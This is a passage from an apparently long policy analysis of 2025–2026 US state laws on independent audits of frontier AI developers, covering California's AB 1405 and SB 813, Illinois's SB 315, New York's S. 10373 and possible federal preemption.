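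Some rules were stricter in the earlier version of the bill described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). That version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. Under the enacted law, a lead auditor could start negotiating a job with the client the day after signing the report. The enacted law also omits the earlier version's express ban on knowingly misrepresenting a material fact in an audit report.

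The auditor's report must give the results and the evidence for them, suggest remedies for any deficiencies where appropriate, and state whether the client followed the internal safety protocols within the audit's scope. It must also list anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in access or evidence. An auditor that withheld a conclusion, as several did in the first European platform audits, would have to record the omission. The report goes only to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

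Licensed accountants must register but can satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's standards. This makes it easier for the Big Four firms to enter the market and avoids applying two sets of conflict-of-interest rules to the same audit. However, an accounting firm that audits a frontier developer will work mainly under rules that accountants wrote for other purposes.

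### Fees and complaints

Registration fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an agency estimate that the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, at least twice what the Department of Justice expected to spend on SB 53 in each year after the first. If fees had to cover $5 million a year, each auditor would pay $100,000 if 50 registered, or $10,000 if 500 did. The state may need to charge less and pay the difference from its general budget if it wants small research groups to register.

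Under AB 1405, anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency must keep each complaint for as long as the auditor stays registered plus ten years, but it doesn't have to investigate. If it finds a violation, it can refer the case to the attorney general and can remove the auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. For complaints about licensed accountants, the California Board of Accountancy investigates instead and reports back. The bill sets no fine for registered auditors who break its rules or for people who audit without registering.

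Outsiders will seldom know enough to complain. For example, an auditor might fail to notice that a developer skipped a promised bioweapons test. The public never sees the audit report, and the developer has no reason to complain about a lenient auditor. The auditor's own employees are in the best position to notice a violation, and the law protects them from retaliation if they report one.

### What a register achieves without compulsory audits

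The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) acknowledged that the bill neither required audits nor prescribed how to conduct them. The Senate Judiciary Committee described the bill as preparation in case the law later required AI audits. As of late August 2026, California still had no law requiring them. Legislators had written audit clauses into several AI bills besides SB 53, including two on companion chatbots. One of the chatbot bills became law without its audit clause, and Newsom vetoed the other.

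A register could make the next audit clause easier to write. The amendment the privacy committee drafted for SB 53 did not define an auditor's independence. A legislator drafting a similar clause in 2029 could require a registered auditor, who would already be subject to the register's conflict rules and complaint process. The state would also know how many firms had registered and what methods they claimed to use, which would give legislators better evidence in the dispute over whether auditors or mandates should come first.

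It is less clear that a register will create many auditors. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called AI auditing "nascent". The privacy committee replied that many AI auditing firms already existed, largely because New York City required audits of hiring software. Those firms entered the market after the audits became compulsory, which weakens the case for a register without an audit requirement. Their experience is also mainly in measuring bias in hiring, which is quite different from checking a frontier developer's safeguards.

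The committee also cited a 2024 KPMG survey in which 91 percent of business leaders called regular audits the most effective way to ensure ethical AI use. KPMG sells audits, and leaders who endorse them in a survey may not be willing to pay for them.

According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature" and warned that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust". The chief executive of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to the audited financial statements that businesses rely on. That comparison is apt as a goal, but AB 1405 requires AI auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" only to the extent that appropriate ones are available.

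In June 2025, the California Assembly voted 62 to 4 for the bill to regulate AI auditors. The bill then stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* dates the decision to hold it to August 29, 2025, the same day the Assembly Appropriations Committee removed the frontier audit requirement from SB 53.

The Senate committee released AB 1405 in August 2026, and amendments on August 25 added most of the independence rules and the procedure for removing auditors. The amendments partly addressed the trade groups' complaint that nobody governed auditors' conduct, but the groups still opposed the bill. The Business Software Alliance now argued that a general framework for auditors would commit the state to a solution before legislators had identified the problem. Anthropic supported the bill as a simple step toward a supply of qualified auditors.

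### How SB 813 changed

SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. Senator Jerry McNerney turned it into an AI bill in 2025, with Fathom, a nonprofit, as its sponsor. The bill's central incentive, protection from lawsuits, shrank over successive versions.

| Version | Who would designate the private verifiers | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|---|
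| First AI version, 2025 | Attorney general | Certification is a defense to liability |
| Later in 2025 | Attorney general | Certification creates a presumption of reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | None |
| July 2026 | A state agency, using the commission's criteria | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

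In the first AI version of the bill, the attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. Each applicant had to submit a plan for certifying AI models and applications, covering risks such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that escape control. The attorney general could accept or reject a plan but not modify it. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certification would have been an affirmative defense, which can defeat a claim even when the plaintiff proves the rest of the case.

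An amendment replaced the defense with a rebuttable presumption. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

The January 2026 version had no liability protection. It proposed a California AI Standards and Safety Commission to designate the verifiers, now called IVOs, and to advise state agencies. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7. By June the bill also gave the commission the job of writing two tiers of standards. The minimum tier would test whether an AI system met California's legal requirements, and the advanced tier whether it substantially exceeded them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) described IVOs as "super-auditors" for the advanced tier.

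The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to set standards for medicine, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the standards would be advisory or would in practice bind companies without the safeguards of normal rulemaking. TechNet, another trade group, warned that companies would face conflicting definitions of best practice, because Ohio was considering an IVO bill and Connecticut had a pilot program.

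In August the legislature removed the commission and both tiers. SB 813 as enacted gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designating IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed company's control. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

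The law states that no company has to use an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or release an AI system in California. In a lawsuit, the fact that an auditor performed an audit "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter" is relevant but does not settle the case. The duty to write standards for AI systems was removed along with the commission, so it is uncertain which standards will qualify. The agency may have to adopt standards written by other bodies.

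The Senate agreed to the final text 37 to 0. Ramos reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that Newsom's office described the two laws as the nation's first standards for independent audits and assessments of AI. Illinois had enacted an audit requirement two months earlier, so the claim holds only if it refers to standards for the assessors. In his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney argued that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to act and that SB 813 codified a main recommendation of Newsom's expert group. The bill matches that recommendation only loosely, because the group meant assessors without commercial ties to developers, and an IVO may charge the developer market rates.

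### The liability incentive

A developer that volunteers for an audit pays for it and risks an embarrassing result, so a voluntary scheme needs to offer something in return. The first versions of SB 813 offered protection in court.

Suppose a developer faces a 1 percent chance each year of a $1 billion judgment over harm from its model, an expected cost of $10 million a year. A complete defense would be worth up to $10 million a year, while a fairly thorough audit might cost about $1 million. A presumption of reasonable care that halved the plaintiffs' chance of winning would be worth $5 million. If the developer could only tell the jury about its audit, and this reduced the plaintiffs' chance by 5 percent, the benefit would be $500,000, less than the price of the audit. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how weakening the protection could remove the financial reason to volunteer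 for an audit.

The enacted clause could make audits riskier for developers because it makes the fact of an audit relevant whether or not the auditor was satisfied. If an IVO had warned a developer about weak safeguards before an attack, the victims' lawyers would want to tell the jury. Developers that expect a good result therefore have the most reason to take part, but the public would gain more from audits of the others.

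But under the stronger protection in the first AI version, someone injured in an attack that used a certified model might have recovered nothing from its developer, even after proving that the developer was careless. The attorney general could have revoked a verifier's designation if a model it certified caused significant harm. Revocation would probably have come too late to help the victim, because the defense depended on whether the model was certified at the time of the injury. LawAI had criticized this kind of liability protection in its comments on the expert group's draft.

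The presumption was a reasonable compromise in principle, since a victim with good evidence could still have won. But most of the evidence about a developer's care is in the developer's own files, and the victim would have had to find enough of it to overcome a certificate from a state-approved body.

### Competition to be lenient

Strong legal protection also makes a lenient verifier more valuable to developers. If certification saves a developer $10 million a year, the developer will look for the verifier most likely to grant it, and verifiers that depend on fees will be tempted to compete by requiring less of developers.

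The enacted law limits this by barring an IVO from accepting a fee that depends on the result and by requiring the agency's suspension procedures to take account of conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and poor documentation. The certificate also gives so little legal protection in court that it is hardly worth shopping around for.

However, the agency will have trouble identifying a lenient IVO. The January 2026 version required IVOs to report the aggregated results of their assessments, the remedies they had prescribed and whether companies had complied. The enacted version requires an annual report only on an IVO's methods and on changes to its governance, funding and application details. An IVO that approved every client could file a complete report without revealing that it had done so. Restoring the earlier requirement would add little burden and would not reveal any individual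 company's results.

The committee's July analysis names Fathom as the bill's sponsor but quotes other supporters in its defense. The Alliance for Secure AI argued that technical rules written into a statute might be obsolete before they took effect, while a permanent commission could keep standards current. It also valued the advanced tier as a credible way for developers to show they exceeded the minimum. The August amendments removed both the commission and the advanced tier, so these arguments do not support the law that Newsom signed. Omidyar Network's argument in *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan) Artificial intelligence* (2026) applies better to the final laws. The philanthropic investment group supported the two bills as complementary parts of a lasting framework, and that framework could serve a voluntary market now and a mandate later.

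The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would have a federal center license IVOs and require large frontier developers to retain one twice a year. The IVO would check compliance and judge whether the developer's safety framework was adequate, and it would have the right to see unredacted materials and question staff. New York's 2026 bill would also require verification and have the state accredit the verifiers. MLex (2026) expects other states to follow California's example in 2027 while federal legislation remains stalled.

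## How Illinois enacted an audit requirement, and New York's new proposal

Illinois enacted the kind of audit requirement that legislators in California and New York had removed from their own bills a year earlier. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, eight weeks after Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed its text. New York could follow, because one of the RAISE Act's sponsors has introduced a bill that would require yearly outside verification. Congress could still override both states.

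### Who needs an audit, and from when

The Illinois General Assembly limited the audit requirement to large frontier developers, meaning those that use more than 10^26 operations in training and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The operation count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot avoid the law by splitting training into stages.

Large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. For example, a start-up that trains a frontier model and earns $600 million in 2028 would qualify on January 1, 2029, and the audit requirement would apply to it from April 1.

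The duty to publish and follow a safety framework also begins on January 1, 2028, so an auditor hired that month would have no earlier period of legally required compliance with the framework to review. The auditor could still examine compliance with the rules on transparency reports and misleading statements, which take effect a year earlier. As in SB 1047, the clause sets no month for hiring the auditor and no deadline for finishing the work. A developer could wait until December 2028 to hire one, and the public might not see the first reports until well into 2029.

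### What the auditor checks

The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which contains the framework requirement and several related duties. It does not cover the sections on incident reporting and whistleblowers. SB 1047 also limited its audit to one section, but that section included a duty of reasonable care and a ban on unreasonably risky releases. Section 10 has neither, so an Illinois auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

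Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, acknowledged this limit when Pritzker signed it. He said a company could do everything in its framework and the model could still be "a risky thing to have out in the world" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). As the next step, he wanted outsiders to judge whether models were ready for release.

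Besides the framework, the auditor must check whether the developer published the required report with each new model, sent the state its summaries of risks from internal use, and redacted only what the law allows. Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If an executive told reporters that the company had tested a model thoroughly for bioweapons risks, the auditor might have to compare that statement with the test records.

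### Independence, competence and access

The Act does not define "independent", but it bans financial ties and fees that depend on the result, issues that SB 1047 had left to a state agency. It also requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, which SB 1047 did not.

The General Assembly did not define "financial interest" either. Owning the developer's shares surely counts, but a past consulting contract may not. A firm that helped write a developer's framework could perhaps audit the developer's compliance with it, a conflict that California's new register of AI auditors is meant to prevent. Illinois's main protection is that the audit report must list everyone who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest.

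Auditors are entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, but the developer may impose security rules, including limits on taking notes and on copying or keeping documents. Some of these rules are sensible when the documents describe ways around a model's safeguards. But an auditor who cannot keep notes will struggle to defend a critical finding, and the Act does not designate anyone to settle disputes over whether a restriction goes too far.

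Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the rules for auditing financial statements, and they also have standards for checking whether a client has complied with specified requirements. Those standards cover how to plan the work and how much evidence to collect, but not how to judge whether a test of a model's bioweapons risk was rigorous. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the state's emergency management agency, which administers the Act, could publish nonbinding guidance on what an adequate audit involves, though the Act does not require it to.

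### The report and who reads it

The audit report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each one and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework
- the people who worked on the audit
- the firm's procedures for handling conflicts of interest, and any conflicts its staff have
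- the audit method and the kinds of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction.

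State officials may see no more of the report than the public does. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Officials may request a copy "with redactions", which the developer has to send them anyway. The attorney general could probably obtain the full text in a lawsuit. Legislators seem to have considered this, because they exempted any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests.

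If a developer promised to test a fine-tuned copy of its model for bioweapons assistance but tested only the original, the auditor would find no record of the promised test and have to decide whether the omission was a material deviation. If it was, the audit report would describe it, and the attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million without showing that anyone had been harmed. But if the developer had blacked out the details of its biosecurity testing, the attorney general might see only that it had departed from some procedure, and might not know whether the case was worth pursuing.

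Failing to get the audit carries the same maximum fines as other violations. The Act sets no penalty for auditors, even those who knowingly sign a false report. Audit firm employees who expose such a report may have some protection, because the General Assembly also amended the state's Whistleblower Act to bar employers from punishing employees who in good faith disclose violations of the AI law.

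| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2026 | 2028 |
| Hardest question for the auditor | Whether safeguards amount to reasonable care | Whether a deviation is material or a statement misleading |
| Audit method | Best practices and binding state rules | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices |
| Auditor's competence | Not specified in the bill | Must be demonstrated, including access to safety experts |
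| Auditor's independence | Left to state rules | No financial interests and no pay tied to results |
| Deadline for publishing the report | None | 30 days after the developer receives it |
| Full report for the attorney general | On request | No explicit right |
| Fine for skipping the audit | Usually none without harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Fine for a reckless auditor | Up to $50,000, then $100,000 | None |

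### How the clause changed in eight days

The first version of the audit clause was much closer to the clauses that had failed. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Edly-Allen filed on May 11, would have required audits starting in January 2027. It required only that audits follow "best practices" and set no qualifications for auditors.

The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained about the gap at a committee hearing two days later, saying the bill would not stop his "next-door neighbor" from auditing a developer, as Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Edly-Allen filed a second version on May 19, also titled *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which contained the final audit clause.

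| | May 11 version | May 19 version |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Auditor's qualifications | None | Demonstrated competence |
| Conflicts of interest | No specific rules | No financial interests or pay tied to results |
| What the auditor reports | Any noncompliance it identifies | Substantial compliance and material deviations |
| Developer's security rules for auditors | Not mentioned | Allowed |
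| State access to the report | Only redactions that federal law requires | The same redactions as in the public copy |
| What compliance with a federal law can replace | Only the incident-reporting section | The whole Act, if the federal law requires equivalent audits |

Curran's objection explains the new rules on who may audit. Other changes made the clause easier for developers to accept, especially the extra year and the end of the state's right to a nearly complete report. According to Schweikert, the amendments reflected requests and recommendations from the emergency management agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. Schweikert does not say who asked for which change, so it is unclear who wanted to limit the state's access to the report.

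### The votes and the sponsors' reasons

The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27, according to LegiScan. Dougherty reports that the five senators who voted no were all Republicans. Curran and the House leaders of both parties signed on as chief co-sponsors on the day of the House vote.

Representative Daniel Didech, who handled the bill in the House, said the audit was there "to verify compliance", according to the local television station WAND. Edly-Allen gave the same reason in committee. The sponsors defended the bill as a whole by arguing that AI risks were already serious and that Congress was failing to act. Didech pointed to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had considered too dangerous to release to the public because of its hacking ability. Wisor testified that three leading developers had reported that their own models could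 meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon.

### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315. OpenAI's support was more surprising because its lobbyists had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 in 2024, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026). Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Politico that the company had also worked to weaken SB 53 and the RAISE Act. He had expected OpenAI to ask Illinois for a law like California's and New York's, "without audits".

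As recently as April 2026, OpenAI backed a very different Illinois bill, SB 3444. SB 3444 would have protected developers from liability for catastrophes they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, as long as they had a public safety plan (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and supported SB 3261, an early form of SB 315.

Within a month OpenAI had changed its position. In written testimony to the Illinois Senate, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer said the company did not support the liability protection in SB 3444 and had been "silent" on it, according to an account in the newsletter Transformer quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). OpenAI endorsed SB 315 the same week.

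By July OpenAI was recommending audits to other states. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) lists "independent, objective audits" among the core elements that state laws should share, alongside safety frameworks and incident reporting. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls his strategy "reverse federalism", which means getting large states to pass matching laws that become a national standard in practice.

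OpenAI has not explained why it accepted audits in 2026. Its strategy gave it a reason to want a law in Illinois, but a law without audits would have been closer to those in the other two states. Criticism of SB 3444 may have influenced the company, which endorsed SB 315 soon afterward. Calvin thought the endorsement looked like a "deliberate reset". But people connected to OpenAI were still fighting a leading supporter of AI regulation when it endorsed audits. Politico reported that a political group funded partly by the company's president, Greg Brockman, had spent well over $1 million against the RAISE Act's lead sponsor, who was running for Congress.

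Anthropic's position changed less. It had supported SB 53 without an audit requirement. In Illinois, it supported a bill with one, suggested amendments and sent representatives to the signing.

### The opponents

NYU Stern names NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, all of which cited the shortage of auditors and standards in their opposition.

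Part of NetChoice's testimony criticized phrases that do not appear in the text the Senate had sent to the House. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) told a House committee on May 26 that the bill banned releasing models that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and that auditors could not judge such a vague standard. She also criticized its definition of "child safety risk". NetChoice may have been working from an earlier bill, SB 3261, which had covered harm to children. The objection about unreasonable risk would have been a fair criticism of SB 1047, but the Illinois drafters had avoided the problem by leaving out such a ban.

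TechNet's criticism addressed the actual clause more closely. On May 20, after the amendments, its representative, Ninia Linero, told senators that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Auditors will have to make some of these judgments, such as which deviations are material. But financial auditors also decide what is material, and the lack of certification is as much a reason for the state to certify auditors as to drop the audit.

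Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. The $500 million revenue threshold exempts those firms, but Kudon replied that this would soon be a modest sum in AI and that small companies adapting large open models could fall within the bill's definitions. His second point may hold for the basic transparency reports, which smaller frontier developers must also publish, but the audit requirement applies only above the revenue threshold.

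Kudon also complained that Illinois was breaking an understanding that three states would follow "the same framework" in the first year of such laws. This objection was stronger for companies that wanted uniform rules, and it makes OpenAI's support for the audit harder to explain.

### Why the clause survived

The votes, the amendments and the companies' endorsements are on record, but the effect of each on the outcome can only be inferred, because few legislators have explained their votes.

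The endorsements were probably the most important difference from 2025. When trade groups told legislators that no developer could comply, supporters could point to two leading developers that had told the Senate they wanted the bill. No frontier developer is known to have publicly supported the audit clauses in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Transformer attributes New York's deletion to "industry opposition", and NYU Stern blames "heavy industry influence", but neither identifies a company or a document. If they are right, industry support could likewise explain why Illinois's clause survived.

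Opponents in Illinois also got the clause changed but not removed. Curran's complaint about unqualified auditors could have been a reason to delete the requirement, but Edly-Allen added auditor qualifications to the bill, and Curran became a co-sponsor. Legislators in New York and California could have made similar changes.

Sponsors also had less to gain by dropping the audit requirement. In 2025, they could drop it in exchange for the country's first rules on safety frameworks and incident reports. By May 2026, the largest developers already faced such rules in two states, so a third law without audits would have changed little. This gave Edly-Allen a good reason to keep the requirement, though she has not said that it influenced her.

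The governors may also have mattered. Wiener was negotiating with Newsom, who had vetoed his previous bill. Lehane told Politico that OpenAI had been especially successful in shaping the California and New York laws through their governors, who worried about losing AI business. A spokesperson for Newsom denied that any one stakeholder had engineered his decisions. When Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, he accused many in Washington of being "captive to special interests", and there is no public sign that he tried to remove the audit.

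Evidence of AI's dangers had grown since 2025, and supporters often cited it. This could explain why nearly every legislator wanted some law, but not why they chose to require audits, since Mythos's hacking ability would have been an equally good argument for government testing.

### New York's staged proposal

Senator Andrew Gounardes, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the Senate, introduced a bill to add outside verification to it on May 15, 2026, four days after the first Illinois text. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would require each large frontier developer to hire a "third party verifier" every year. The verifier would report on:

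- whether the developer complied with its framework, and any instances in which it did not
- where the framework needs more detail before anyone can check compliance
- whether the developer's redactions were lawful
- whether its statements to the public or the government conflict with the verifier's findings

The last two items are among the bill's best features. Calvin argued in 2024 that auditors could stop companies from redacting too much, and this bill would explicitly make that part of their job. It would also require the comparison with public statements, a duty that an Illinois auditor has to infer from the ban on misleading statements.

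The verifier would get unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary, and the developer could not tie the verifier's pay to the results. The verifier would publish a summary within 60 days of finishing the report, and the developer would have to link to it. In Illinois the developer publishes the summary, which gives it more control over how the findings are presented. New York's attorney general and the RAISE Act's new regulatory office could inspect the full report, which would be exempt from public records requests.

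The rules on who may act as verifier would change over time:

| Date | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Early 2027 at the earliest | Developers start hiring verifiers of their choice, as long as neither has a financial stake in the other |
| July 1, 2028 | Deadline for the regulatory office to issue rules on accreditation, access and the content of reports |
| January 1, 2029 | Developers may hire only accredited verifiers |
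| Every year | The office reviews its rules and updates them where necessary |

The office would accredit only verifiers that have enough expertise in both corporate compliance and AI safety and can deal with conflicts of interest. It could withdraw accreditation and make verifiers' employees wait before taking jobs with frontier developers. The express ban on financial stakes applies only until 2029, so after that the office would have to keep it in force through its own rules.

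This schedule answers the shortage argument better than a late start date alone. SB 53 would have given the profession more than four years to develop, but with no guaranteed clients and no agency to write standards. Under Gounardes's bill, audit firms would have paying clients from the start, and the office could study the first reports before deciding what to require. The office would also learn which firms do good work.

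The early reports would probably be uneven, because developers could choose any firm without a financial stake and no official method would exist. The public might trust those reports too much. The bill also leaves only six months between the deadline for the rules and the start of mandatory accreditation. If the office had accredited only one or two firms by January 2029, developers would have little choice, and those firms could struggle to serve them all. The bill has no exception for a developer that cannot find an accredited verifier. Legislators could let the office extend the first stage by a year if too few firms qualified.

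The Senate referred the bill to its Internet and Technology Committee, which also handled the RAISE Act. New York had not enacted it by July 22, when DLA Piper described the Illinois law as the only AI law in the country with an audit requirement. If the legislature does not pass the bill before the current two-year session ends on December 31, 2026, a legislator will have to reintroduce it. DLA Piper also notes that Virginia has ordered a study of a system based on independent verification organizations.

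### What federal action would mean for Illinois

Illinois enacted its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, according to Skadden. President Trump had already issued an executive order discouraging such laws. The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that in June 2026 he urged Congress to supersede state AI rules. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, but an act of Congress can override one. If Congress overrode state laws before 2028 without creating a replacement, Illinois might never receive an audit report.

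The General Assembly prepared for a milder outcome, in which Congress regulates developers but leaves state law in force. Under Section 17, a developer can satisfy the Illinois law by complying with a federal one, as long as the federal rules include independent audits at least roughly equivalent to the state's. The May 11 draft would have let developers substitute federal compliance only for the state's incident-reporting rules, so the audit requirement would have stayed in force. The May 19 version extended the option to the whole Act and added the audit condition. Section 17 would have no effect if Congress overrode the state law, because Illinois cannot set conditions on being overridden.

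The Great American AI Act, a draft that would require developers to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year, would probably replace the Illinois audit with a more demanding one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far. But in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he also considers it "net-negative as written" because it would override so many other state AI laws.

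Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a narrower override. Congress would displace state law only after passing strong federal rules, and only for functions it expressly takes over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators. Any ambiguity would be resolved in the states' favor. Under that approach, a federal testing law would probably leave the Illinois audit in place unless Congress also took over compliance audits.

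OpenAI also wants a single national standard and recommends that federal law include independent audits. Lehane argues that the federal government should lead testing of the most advanced models because it has the expertise and access to classified information, and that states should not conduct highly technical reviews. The Illinois audit mostly avoids that conflict because it checks a company's conduct.

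OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what should happen after a model fails a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* says the evaluator in OpenAI's federal plan could not block a release, whereas Anthropic would let the government block or reverse one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares this to aircraft inspection. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wants qualified third parties to test models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

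Amodei went further in November 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside AI companies, and government power to block dangerous training. Evaluators inside a company could notice a skipped bioweapons test before the model's release, while an Illinois auditor might discover it a year later. But testing a model does not show whether the company kept its other promises, so a state could still have good reason to require a compliance audit. If Congress adopted Amodei's plan without overriding state law, the Illinois auditor could use the federal test results as evidence and spend more time on the company's records.
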